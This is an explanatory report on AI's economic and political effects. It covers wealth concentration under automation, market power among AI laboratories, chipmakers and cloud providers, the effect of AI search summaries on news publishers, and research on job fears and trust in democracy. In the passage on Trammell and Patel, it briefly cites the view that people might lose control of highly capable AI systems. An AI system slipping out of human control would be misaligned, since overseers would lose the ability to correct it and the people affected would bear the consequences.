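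Over the latest year the order is reversed, with the top 1%'s wealth growing faster than the bottom half's. The bottom half's wealth grew from $4.0 trillion to $4.3 trillion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, or about 7%, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. The top 1% had $52.1 trillion at the start of that year, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, and about $60.5 trillion at the end, a gain of about 16%. The average gain per household was about $4,100 in the bottom half and $6 million in the top 1%. Adjusting for inflation would reduce both gains.

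Shares held through pension plans spread the benefits of a boom more widely. In a defined-contribution plan, the saver's pension depends on how the investments perform. Households between the 50th and 90th wealth percentiles hold 39.5% of the wealth in these plans, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 50th to 90th Wealth Percentiles*. The top 0.1% hold 1.2%, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. The rest of the top 1% hold 10.6%.

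The worked example left these plans out. Suppose 8 of its 100 units of wealth are shares held in defined-contribution plans, and the top 1% own 12% of them. If all share prices rise by 20%, the top 1%'s share of wealth goes from 32% to 32.8% instead of 33.1%. The plans therefore reduce the effect by about a quarter. Defined-benefit plans, which promise a fixed pension, reduce it less, because the employer usually benefits if the investments do well. The Federal Reserve's series includes both kinds of plan, but not Social Security, the state pension, on which poorer households rely most.

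The series also compares groups, not the same households over time. If a founder's company collapses, she drops out of the top 0.1% and someone newly rich takes her place. Zwick points out that some companies that did well ten years ago are now struggling, and he considers the recent split an "artifact" of particular economic shocks, not a deep change in the economy. People who get rich through new companies still concentrate wealth, but a top group whose members keep changing is less like a hereditary class.

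### Would full automation concentrate wealth without limit?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the most extreme long-run prediction. They argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but could be right about a future in which machines do all the work. They predict that unless governments intervene, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines took over the work, or to their heirs. This conclusion depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

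The first is that capital can fully replace workers. In the past it couldn't, so the return on adding capital fell as more of it accumulated. A firm with nine drivers gains little from a tenth lorry. If lorries drive themselves, the tenth is as useful as the first, and the owner can keep reinvesting the profits without running short of drivers.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, objects in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that people will go on wanting things made by other people. Restrepo's theory also allows for some human work, although he expects its share of income to approach zero. If owners spent 5% of all income on human performers, carers and cooks, that 5% would still go to workers. It would slow the concentration of wealth only if the workers could save enough of it to buy assets.

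Trammell and Patel's argument also requires the rich to accumulate wealth faster than other owners. If everyone earned the same return and reinvested the same fraction of it, the top 1% would keep their current 32.5% share of wealth forever. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more of their income and to have better access to the most profitable investments, such as private companies that small savers can't buy into. Fagereng's evidence on returns supports part of this, but it is unknown whether the difference would survive full automation. If AI gave everyone equally good investment advice, for example, the gap in returns might shrink.

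The size of the difference determines how soon the prediction would come true. If the top 1%'s wealth grew by 1% a year relative to everyone else's, their share would go from 32.5% to about 57% in a century and 90% in three centuries. At 5% a year, their share would reach 90% in about 60 years.

Finally, fortunes have to last. Heirs squander them, divide them up, invest them badly or give them away, and wars and taxes also destroy them. In the simplified model above, the top 1%'s share settles at a stable level as long as fortunes end faster than they grow (d is larger than m), and approaches 100% only if m catches up with d. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could bring this about by making the world more stable and letting people control how their descendants use the money.

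This premise is the weakest because it requires the law to protect the same property claims for centuries while everything else changes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), doubts that people would stay in control of AI systems that could do everything better than they can. If people lost control, owning shares today might be worth nothing. Voters who own almost nothing might also refuse to respect existing property claims, if they could still change the law.

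The extreme conclusion fails if any of these premises is false, but a milder one can still hold. If machines did most of the work and the rich saved only slightly more than others, the top 1% could own over half of all wealth within a century, even if many people made and lost fortunes in that time.

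## Market power among AI suppliers and platforms

AI companies' shares are valued highly partly because investors expect large future profits. Those profits depend on how easily customers can switch suppliers. If many companies sell equally good AI, they have to undercut one another, and most of the gains go to the people and firms that use it.

A market is concentrated if a few firms make most of the sales. A firm has market power if it can keep its prices above its costs without losing its customers. Firms have ownership ties if one owns part of another or has a right to part of its income. A market can have any of these features without the others. For example, two petrol stations at the same crossroads form a concentrated market, but if each has to match the other's price, neither can charge much more than its costs.

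### Measuring concentration

Economists call the sum of squared market shares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

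The score depends on how the market is defined. Suppose these four firms sell chatbots, and chatbots make up half of a wider market for information, with thousands of small suppliers in the other half. In the wider market, the four firms' shares are 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the score drops to about 750, although no firm has changed. A high score can also have a harmless cause. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms may have won customers from worse ones.

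The index also ignores ownership ties. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reproduces an estimate that OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. Counted separately, the three contribute 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as one supplier raises the contribution to 4,810.

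### Why there may be room for only a few suppliers

Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, while serving one more user costs little. If a model costs $10 billion to train and $50 a year to run for each user, a company with a billion users needs $60 from each to break even in a year, and a company with 100 million users needs $150. The smaller company can match the larger one's price only at a loss. One model can also do work for many industries, so a successful company can spread the training cost over even more customers.

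Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing to train the leading models roughly tripled every year for about 15 years. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion, and expected it to reach $5 billion or $10 billion by 2025 and 2026.

The number of AI laboratories that can survive depends on whether the market grows as fast as training costs. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each laboratory has to spend $10 billion a year on training. The market can then support six laboratories. If training costs triple while the market doubles, it can support only four. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster. They also point out that Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its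 founding, so high costs did not keep out a newcomer with enough money.

GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, are hard to make. Nvidia had 90% of the market for them in 2023, according to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That share alone puts the market above 8,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration with a maximum of 10,000. In the same year, three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing, or computing power rented from someone else's data centre. Large profits attract investment, which should eventually ease the shortage of chips and data centres, but much of that investment comes from companies that are already dominant. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are as high as $660 billion.

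User data may also favour the leading companies. A company with more users collects more conversations to train on, which could improve its model and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra think this effect matters for AI models, as it does for digital platforms, although user data are not the main way the models improve. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon stop helping much.

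A laboratory can also use its best model to help build the next one, so a small lead might grow into a large one. Google's chief executive reported in 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Even so, the lead has kept passing from one laboratory to another, so either this advantage is still small or several laboratories have it at once.

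Customers may also stay with a supplier because leaving is expensive, as it was for the insurer that had built its work around one model. Korinek and Vipra add that flat monthly fees discourage people from paying for two chatbots, and that common technical standards would make switching easier for businesses. The OECD warns that switching may become more expensive as companies connect AI agents to their computer systems and need security products to protect them.

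A company can bundle AI with a product that people already use. Suppose an office pays $30 a month per person for email and documents, and the supplier offers an AI assistant for $5 more. A rival's assistant is better but costs $20. Many offices will choose the $5 one, and the rival may go out of business. A white paper from ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, argues that authorities should judge built-in assistants in context rather than mechanically copy their approach to earlier technology platforms. This is reasonable because the office in this example saves money. It loses only if the rival disappears and the bundle's price then rises, or if the better assistant was worth the extra $15.

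The European Union (EU) has acted against some of these advantages. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share search data and to open Android, its phone operating system, to competing AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rival search engines and chatbots will receive daily records for five years at prices based on cost.

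### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The table shows the sums the staff compiled from press reports and company statements.

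| Partnership | Investment in the laboratory | What the laboratory agreed to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

When a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory that buys its computing, much of the money returns to the investor. Suppose the company invests $4 billion and the laboratory spends all of it on the company's cloud. If providing that computing costs $3 billion, the cloud company has bought a $4 billion stake for $3 billion. It also has a large customer that will find it hard to leave.

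The contracts gave the investors other advantages. In at least one partnership, the laboratory had to offer new models on its partner's cloud as soon as it released them on its own service. At least one investor saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the computing that AI would need. All three investors also develop AI models that may compete with those of their partners.

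Moving to a different cloud can be slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Some chips are available from only one cloud company, and software written for Nvidia's chips often has to be rewritten for other companies' chips.

A cloud company that owns part of a laboratory may also treat the laboratory's rivals worse. A 20% owner receives 20 cents of every extra dollar of profit the laboratory makes, so it has a reason to give the laboratory scarce chips first. In 2023 one of the three investors wrote in an internal document that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The document does not establish that the partnership caused this shortage.

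Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its press release that such partnerships can lock companies in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. The Lexington Institute replies in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the staff had no disturbing findings to report. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their report is good evidence of what the contracts contained up to September 2024, but weak evidence of their effect on prices or competing laboratories. The companies may have changed the terms since.

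### What has happened to prices and rivals

So far, the market for AI models has not behaved like an emerging monopoly, in which we would expect prices to stay high, few new companies to enter and one company to stay ahead. The OECD calculates that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The number of companies developing these models rose from 9 to 47 over the same period.

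The OECD also tracks which models offer the best quality at a given price. Eight companies now have a model in this group, up from two about three years ago, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. Even so, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large firms dominate it, and most of the leading models come from the United States or China. Current market shares are hard to find, so nobody can calculate a reliable index for 2026.

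Falling prices do not rule out market power, because costs may have fallen even faster. If the cost of running a task drops from $9 to 50 cents and the price drops from $10 to $2, the customer pays 80% less, but the supplier's price rises from about 1.1 times its cost to four times. Customers may also spend more in total. If the price of text falls to a fifth of its old level, an AI agent that uses 20 times as much text as a chatbot costs the customer four times what the chatbot used to, although it may also finish a much larger job.

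Open-weight models limit what AI laboratories can charge. The best of them are now Chinese and some months behind the leading proprietary models. If last year's best model summarised contracts well and a free model now matches it, a law firm has no reason to pay a laboratory much for that task. A laboratory can charge extra only for what its newest model does better. The law firm still pays for the computers that run the free model, so open models take income from laboratories but not from chip makers or cloud companies.

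Companies may not release free models forever. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and had entered the market late. A company that caught up with the leaders might prefer to charge for its models. The OECD adds that releasing open models can strengthen a large company if other firms build their products around its standards.

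Losses are even harder to interpret than prices. According to Korinek and Vipra, the leading laboratories' prices in late 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models. In the earlier example, a company that charges each user the $50 it costs to serve them recovers none of the $10 billion it spent on training. Customers benefit from such low prices, but the prices may not last. Many digital platforms competed fiercely and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could raise their profits.

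AI might not follow that pattern, because it lacks one of the things that made platforms hard to leave. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas ChatGPT is about as useful to someone whose friends use a different chatbot. The evidence up to 2026 supports the view that competition between laboratories has helped users, but it can't show whether as many laboratories will still be competing once investors want a return.

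### Where the profits may go instead

Competition between AI laboratories does not guarantee that the gains reach users, because the laboratories buy most of what they need from less competitive markets. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides the industry into layers that include capital, hardware, infrastructure, data, research and models. The table uses invented figures to show how $100 from a customer might pass through three of these layers.

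| | Income | Paid to the next layer | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | $100 | $80 for computing | $20 | $0 |
| Cloud company | $80 | $50 for chips | $20 | $10 |
| Chip designer | $50 | $15 for manufacturing | $5 | $30 |

In this example the laboratory earns nothing, and a study of AI models would find a perfectly competitive market, but the owners of the other two companies still earn $40. More competition between laboratories would not reduce that profit and might raise it, since there would be more bidders for the same chips. Chip profits would fall if Google, Amazon or others could supply enough good chips of their own.

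The cloud companies' profits are less secure because they are paying for data centres before they know how much AI people will buy. If demand falls short, the chip designer will already have its money. The OECD also notes that countries without a strong AI industry can gain from using the technology but would capture little of the profit from developing it.

Profits may also go to whoever controls the way people reach AI. Most people use whatever AI their phone, office software or search engine offers without comparing models first, so the owner of that product can decide which AI they see. The owner can also decide whose work the AI uses and how much to pay for it.

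### AI summaries in search and news publishers

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by its own AI, above the ordinary links on many search pages. Searchers don't pay for them, so Google's market power can't show up as a high price. But publishers depend on Google to reach readers, so Google can use their articles on terms they might refuse from a smaller company.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examines the browsing records of 900 American adults. The sample covered 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To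 Click on Links*.

In Pew's data, websites received about 40% fewer visits from Google searches with an AI summary (90 per 1,000 searches) than from those without one (150 per 1,000). The summaries probably did not cause all of that difference, because Pew compared different searches rather than the same searches with and without a summary. Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others, and a person who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to visit a website.

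Google defends its summaries by pointing to growth in searches. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that summaries were producing over 10% more searches of the kinds that show them. An extra 10% would turn 1,000 searches into 1,100 and 90 visits into 99. If the summaries caused the whole gap that Pew found, searches would have to grow by about 67% to bring websites back to 150 visits. Growth of about 10% could make up for the loss only if the summaries caused a small part of the gap.

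Evidence from publishers is less complete. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* also links to a report that MailOnline, a British news site, had a 56% lower click-through rate when a summary appeared, but this figure covers only one site, which has an interest in the outcome. Five French publishing organisations complained to the European Commission on 29 October 2026, three months after Google launched the summaries in France, but their public statement gives no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

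Better data may come from the United Kingdom, where Google must report users' clicks from AI Overviews from 3 December 2026 (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). Publishers will then be able to see how many readers the summaries send them, but they will still have to estimate how many they would have had without the summaries.

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI search features without losing their place in the ordinary results. Google must also link clearly to its sources and let publishers refuse to have their articles used for fine-tuning, which adjusts an AI model after its main training. It has nine months to comply and must publish a report every six months, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, an article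 on the Taiwanese news site iThome. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google will extend the controls worldwide.

The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate payment for their work, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). This may work for a newspaper with exclusive stories. But if ten newspapers cover the same bus strike and one opts out, Google can still answer readers by summarising the other nine, and the paper that opted out gains few visits. All ten would have more bargaining power if they refused together, but each would be tempted to stay in for the few clicks the summary provides.

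The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's AI features in December 2025, and it could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. The Commission gave publishers until 28 August 2026 to judge Google's AI opt-out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). It has not announced a result.

In July 2026, in a decision separate from this investigation, the Commission found that Google ranks its own services, such as flight and hotel search, above those of competitors (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026)). It fined the company €460 million, about 0.13% of its revenue. The finding did not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026)).

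### Why lost income for newsrooms could affect trust

A modest loss of readers can be serious for a newspaper with small profits. Suppose a local paper earns $100,000 a month, $60,000 of it from advertising on its website, and spends $96,000. Google sends it 40% of its visitors, half of those come from searches that now show a summary, and clicks from those searches fall by 40%. The paper then loses 8% of its visitors. If advertising income falls by the same percentage, the paper loses $4,800 a month, and its $4,000 profit becomes an $800 loss. A paper that relies on subscriptions would lose less at first, but it might also find fewer new subscribers.

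If the newspaper saves money by no longer sending a reporter to the local court and council, its stories can all still be accurate, but readers will learn less. Some may start to rely on rumours about the council that they can't check against a report, and come to distrust councillors who have done nothing wrong. People who read only the summaries may also not notice which newspaper did the reporting, so it gets neither the income nor the credit.

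Trust in a council could also stay the same or even rise while the council comes to deserve it less. Councillors who know that no reporter is watching may award contracts to their friends, and if nobody finds out, there are fewer scandals to reduce trust.

Pew's study measures only the first step in this argument, the loss of clicks. Showing the later steps would require evidence that newsrooms cut reporting because of AI summaries, and that courts and councils, or people's opinions of them, changed where that reporting disappeared. Newspapers were losing advertising to online platforms long before AI summaries existed, so a comparison of towns with and without a local reporter would have to separate the effects of the summaries from those of the earlier losses.

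## Job fears, inequality and trust in political institutions

Losing local reporters would affect trust slowly, but AI's effects on jobs and incomes could reduce it more directly. If workers think AI is taking their livelihoods while a few owners collect the gains, they may turn against the politicians who let it happen. But trust in politicians was already falling before AI spread, so a drop in trust alone would not show that AI caused it.

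### The decline before AI

*A crisis of political trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys of more than five million people in 143 countries, conducted between 1958 and 2019. In democracies, trust in parliaments, governments and political parties fell, while trust in the police, the civil service and the legal system stayed level or rose.

Some countries differ from this global picture. Political trust has been rising in Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, according to the researchers' article in The News Minute, *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*. Courts and other legal institutions have lost trust across much of eastern Europe and Latin America and, it seems, recently in the United States.

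These data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused any of the decline they show. The evidence for later years is more limited. Riso writes that Eurofound's surveys show falling trust in national institutions since the pandemic. That fall also began before ChatGPT, and the years since have brought high inflation and a war in Europe, which could have lowered trust on their own.

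To show that AI has lowered trust, researchers would have to find a faster decline than the old trend predicts. Suppose 50% of a country's people trusted parliament in 1992 and 35% did in 2022, a fall of half a point a year. If 33% trust it in 2026, the old trend explains the whole drop. If 28% do, the trend leaves about 5 points unexplained, and AI is only one possible cause.

Researchers disagree about how much a loss of trust in politicians threatens democracy. In the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), Will Jennings, who co-wrote the global study, notes that people still strongly support democratic ideals and suggests that distrustful citizens may want more democracy. By contrast, Kelly's *Political distrust and preferences for regime type* (2025), which followed countries and individuals over time and included an experiment with about 5,000 Americans, finds that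 distrust of politicians and institutions lowers support for democracy and raises support for authoritarian rule. Kelly argues that people who doubt their government's competence also come to doubt that democracy can solve serious problems.

### How lost work and inequality could lower trust

A translator who loses her job to AI may blame the government for not regulating AI, not retraining her or not paying her enough to live on. Her trust will fall only if she thinks the government could have helped her and didn't. She might instead blame her employer, the AI company, immigrants or herself. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents think AI replaces workers and causes a range of other economic harms. They favour taxing and regulating AI, but also restricting immigration.

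Job losses alone would have to be enormous to lower a country's average trust in parliament by much. If 1% of workers lost their jobs to AI and their trust fell by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, average trust among workers would fall by only 0.02 points. If half of all workers feared for their jobs and their trust fell by 0.3 points, the average would fall by 0.15 points. A large fall in trust would therefore have to come mostly from people who still have work.

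Inequality could also lower trust among people whose own incomes are rising. If a nurse's pay goes up by 1% while shareholders' wealth goes up by 16%, she may conclude that the rules favour them, especially if the government has just cut shareholders' taxes. She would first have to notice the difference. Few people know that the richest 1% of Americans now own 32.5% of household wealth, up from 29.7%, but many will have heard that Elon Musk became a trillionaire. If rich people do have too much influence over policy, her distrust is justified, and reassuring her would not solve the problem.

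Lost income and lost standing may have different effects. A former accountant on generous benefits might still feel that society has no use for him. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that only 26% of the workers he could classify valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. The others put purpose, community or status first. A fifth of all workers said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. The offers were hypothetical, and people might choose differently if the money were real. But the answers suggest that cash payments would not prevent all the resentment that automation might cause.

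### Older evidence on inequality and automation

Some of the evidence that inequality lowers trust comes from comparing countries. Denmark, Norway and Sweden are relatively equal, and political trust has been rising in all three. In *Can political trust be rebuilt?*, Valgarðsson suggests that governments could build on more equal societies to regain trust, for example by giving randomly selected citizens a role in political decisions.

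A comparison like this can't show that equality causes trust. Corrupt officials can increase inequality by favouring their friends and also reduce trust in the government. Kelly's review of earlier research lists corruption, scandals and poor economic performance among the causes of distrust. Trust could also reduce inequality, if people who trust their government are more willing to pay redistributive taxes. Ecuador is a counterexample, since trust has risen there although it is much more unequal than the Nordic countries.

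The evidence on automation is about voting. According to Jacobs's review of this research, workers threatened by earlier automation became more likely to support right-wing populist parties, which often don't want more generous welfare. Welfare payments also seem to have done little to reduce this support. One explanation is that these workers resented losing status more than losing income.

However, votes for populist parties don't measure distrust, because some people vote for them to reduce immigration and may trust the courts and the civil service as much as anyone else. Regions with many factory robots may also have lost jobs to foreign competition, so the two causes are hard to separate. AI also threatens different workers than robots did. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29%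 of manual and service workers. White-collar workers with savings and degrees may not react to this threat the way machine operators reacted to robots in the 1990s.

### An experiment on AI as a replacement for workers

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, tested whether people lose faith in democracy when they think AI destroys jobs. They first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than those who thought it creates jobs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

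The interviews took place in April and May 2021, according to Tognetti's *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026). ChatGPT came out a year and a half later, so people can't have been thinking of today's chatbots and agents. Their opinions were also milder than the headlines about the study suggest. The average answer was 3.16 on a 5-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. If 3 is neutral, Europeans leaned only slightly towards thinking that AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

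The survey can't show which attitude came first. Someone who already thinks the country is badly run may expect any new technology to turn out badly too. To rule this out, Granulo and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI mainly replaces workers or one in which it mainly creates jobs. Those who read about AI replacing workers reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's development. An earlier version of the article had only one experiment, with 400 Americans.

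The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the texts must have caused the difference in the answers. This is good evidence that the way people talk about AI can affect what others say about democracy, at least for a few minutes.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. ScienceBlog calls it "very large" but gives no figure. By a common convention, even a "large" effect is 0.8 standard deviations, which puts the average member of one group at about the 79th percentile of the other. A short text is unlikely to change people's settled views of democracy that much. Participants may instead have been judging the imagined future, in which a government has let AI take millions of jobs. People can say they would lose trust in such a government without trusting the present one any less.

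The experiments also compared two opposite texts, so they can't show how much of the effect came from each. Suppose people who read nothing would rate their trust at 5 out of 10. The difference between the groups would be 1 point if the job-loss text lowered trust to 4 and the job-creation text had no effect, but also if the job-loss text had no effect and the job-creation text raised trust to 6. People outside an experiment hear both kinds of message, so some of the effects may cancel out.

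The survey and the experiments also measured slightly different things, since the survey was about satisfaction with democracy and the experiments were about trust. Neither amounts to the "democratic legitimacy" in the article's title.

The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* did not examine the psychological mechanism behind this effect, so we don't know whether participants blamed the government, felt powerless or became more pessimistic in general. The researchers suggest telling people that democratic choices can shape what AI does to jobs. This might raise trust at first, but could lower it further if governments then did nothing and many people lost their jobs.

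### Experiments in which opinions barely moved

Other experiments suggest that news about AI has less influence on people's opinions. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast.

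The forecasts had little effect on when people expected to lose their jobs, or on whether they supported policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased their worry about losing work, perhaps because they found it more believable than the others. The study did not test trust in institutions, so it doesn't directly contradict Granulo and colleagues. But if people ignore a warning that AI will take their jobs within two years, similar warnings in the news may do little damage to their trust in government. Americans may be easier to convince now, since AI agents can do far more than the chatbots of early 2024.

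Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They showed 11,418 people either nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised to promote AI because it would create jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants could then sign one of three petitions or none.

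In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or took away.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
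| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The statements changed what people wanted from politicians, but only by a few points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed. A follow-up of this size could easily miss a difference of 3 points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the original 6.7. Battiston and colleagues point out that Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys and may have drawn people's attention away from AI.

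The two experiments seem to conflict on political engagement. In Granulo and colleagues' study, people who read about job losses were less willing to get involved than those who read about job creation. In Battiston and colleagues' study, people who read the pessimistic statement were nearly 4 points more willing to sign a petition than those who read the optimistic one. One possible reason is that the pessimistic statement came from a politician who promised to help. If people lose trust because they feel that nobody will protect them, such a promise might prevent some of the damage. Neither experiment tested this, and signing a petition is only one way of taking part in politics. Saying you would sign is also a poor guide to whether you will, since about 43% of all participants said they would sign but only about 3% did.

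Battiston and colleagues suggest another way in which AI could lower trust. In their survey, 66% of people thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and most wanted politicians to act, but the main parties in all three countries rarely mentioned AI in their programmes or on Facebook. Voters may conclude that politicians don't care about their concerns, and take less part in politics. This is a possibility, not a result of the experiment. The questionnaire did ask about trust in government, parties, unions and technology tycoons, but the main findings are about policies and petitions.

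### Fear for one's own job and fear for an industry

A newer survey by Jacobs, from June and July 2026, suggests that worry about one's own job matters less than worry about other people's. In a UK-only part of the survey, workers said how far they agreed that the economic and political system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful. Jacobs compared their answers with whether they expected AI to replace their own job and whether they expected it to harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry.

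The table shows how many standard deviations more strongly people agreed that the system is rigged, associated with each additional standard deviation of worry. It groups people by what they value most about work.

| Valued most | Worry about own job | Worry about jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Purpose | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Community | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.01 | 0.30 |

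All of the figures for the industry are statistically significant, but none of those for people's own jobs are. An association of 0.2 standard deviations is modest: it would move the average person to about the 58th percentile.

Losing one's own job is usually worse than seeing others lose theirs, but many people who expected AI to replace their job were not pessimistic about it. Among those who valued status most, 54% thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who valued pay most. Someone who uses AI every day may expect it to take over her job and also expect to find a better one. Similarly, the statements Battiston and colleagues used changed people's opinions about policy without making them think their own jobs were in more danger.

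Jacobs suggests that people who value work for more than money become most convinced that the system is rigged when they expect AI to harm their industry, but his own figures don't support this. Taken together, the three groups who value something other than pay most differ from those who value pay most by only 0.01 standard deviations, far less than the margin of error. They do become more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, but that is a different question.

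The results also don't fit the older pattern linking automation to populism. Across the four countries, workers who feared for their own jobs were no more likely to support a right-wing or populist party. Those who expected AI to harm their industry were, if anything, less likely to do so, though this was clear only among people who valued purpose or status most.

Jacobs stresses that his survey can't establish causes. People who already think the system is rigged may assume that AI will be used against workers. Jacobs works at both Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Google DeepMind supported the survey, though the results are not especially favorable to AI companies.

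### Actual job losses

No study has yet shown that losing a job to AI lowers people's trust in institutions. The experiments changed what people read, and the surveys compared people with different expectations. Researchers would have to question the same workers before and after losing a job to measure its effect.

Suppose a survey followed customer service workers, of whom a third lost their jobs to AI, a third lost them because their company went bankrupt, and a third stayed employed. If trust in parliament fell equally in both groups that lost their jobs and did not change among those who stayed employed, unemployment would explain the fall, and AI would matter only because it caused some of the unemployment. If trust fell more among workers replaced by AI, the reason for the job loss would matter too. Such a study would need to start before the layoffs, and employers would have to be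 honest about the reasons for them.

A survey about fear of AI would also miss many of the people AI may already have affected. In the American payroll data, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. A graduate who can't find a job can't tell whether the cause was AI, high interest rates or better candidates. She may lose trust in the government without ever thinking about AI.

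## False information and doubt about genuine evidence

AI could also damage trust even if no one loses a job, because it makes false information easy to produce. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the person spreading it intends. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive. A man who invents a story about closed polling stations to keep his opponents at home is spreading disinformation, while a neighbour who believes it and forwards it is spreading misinformation.

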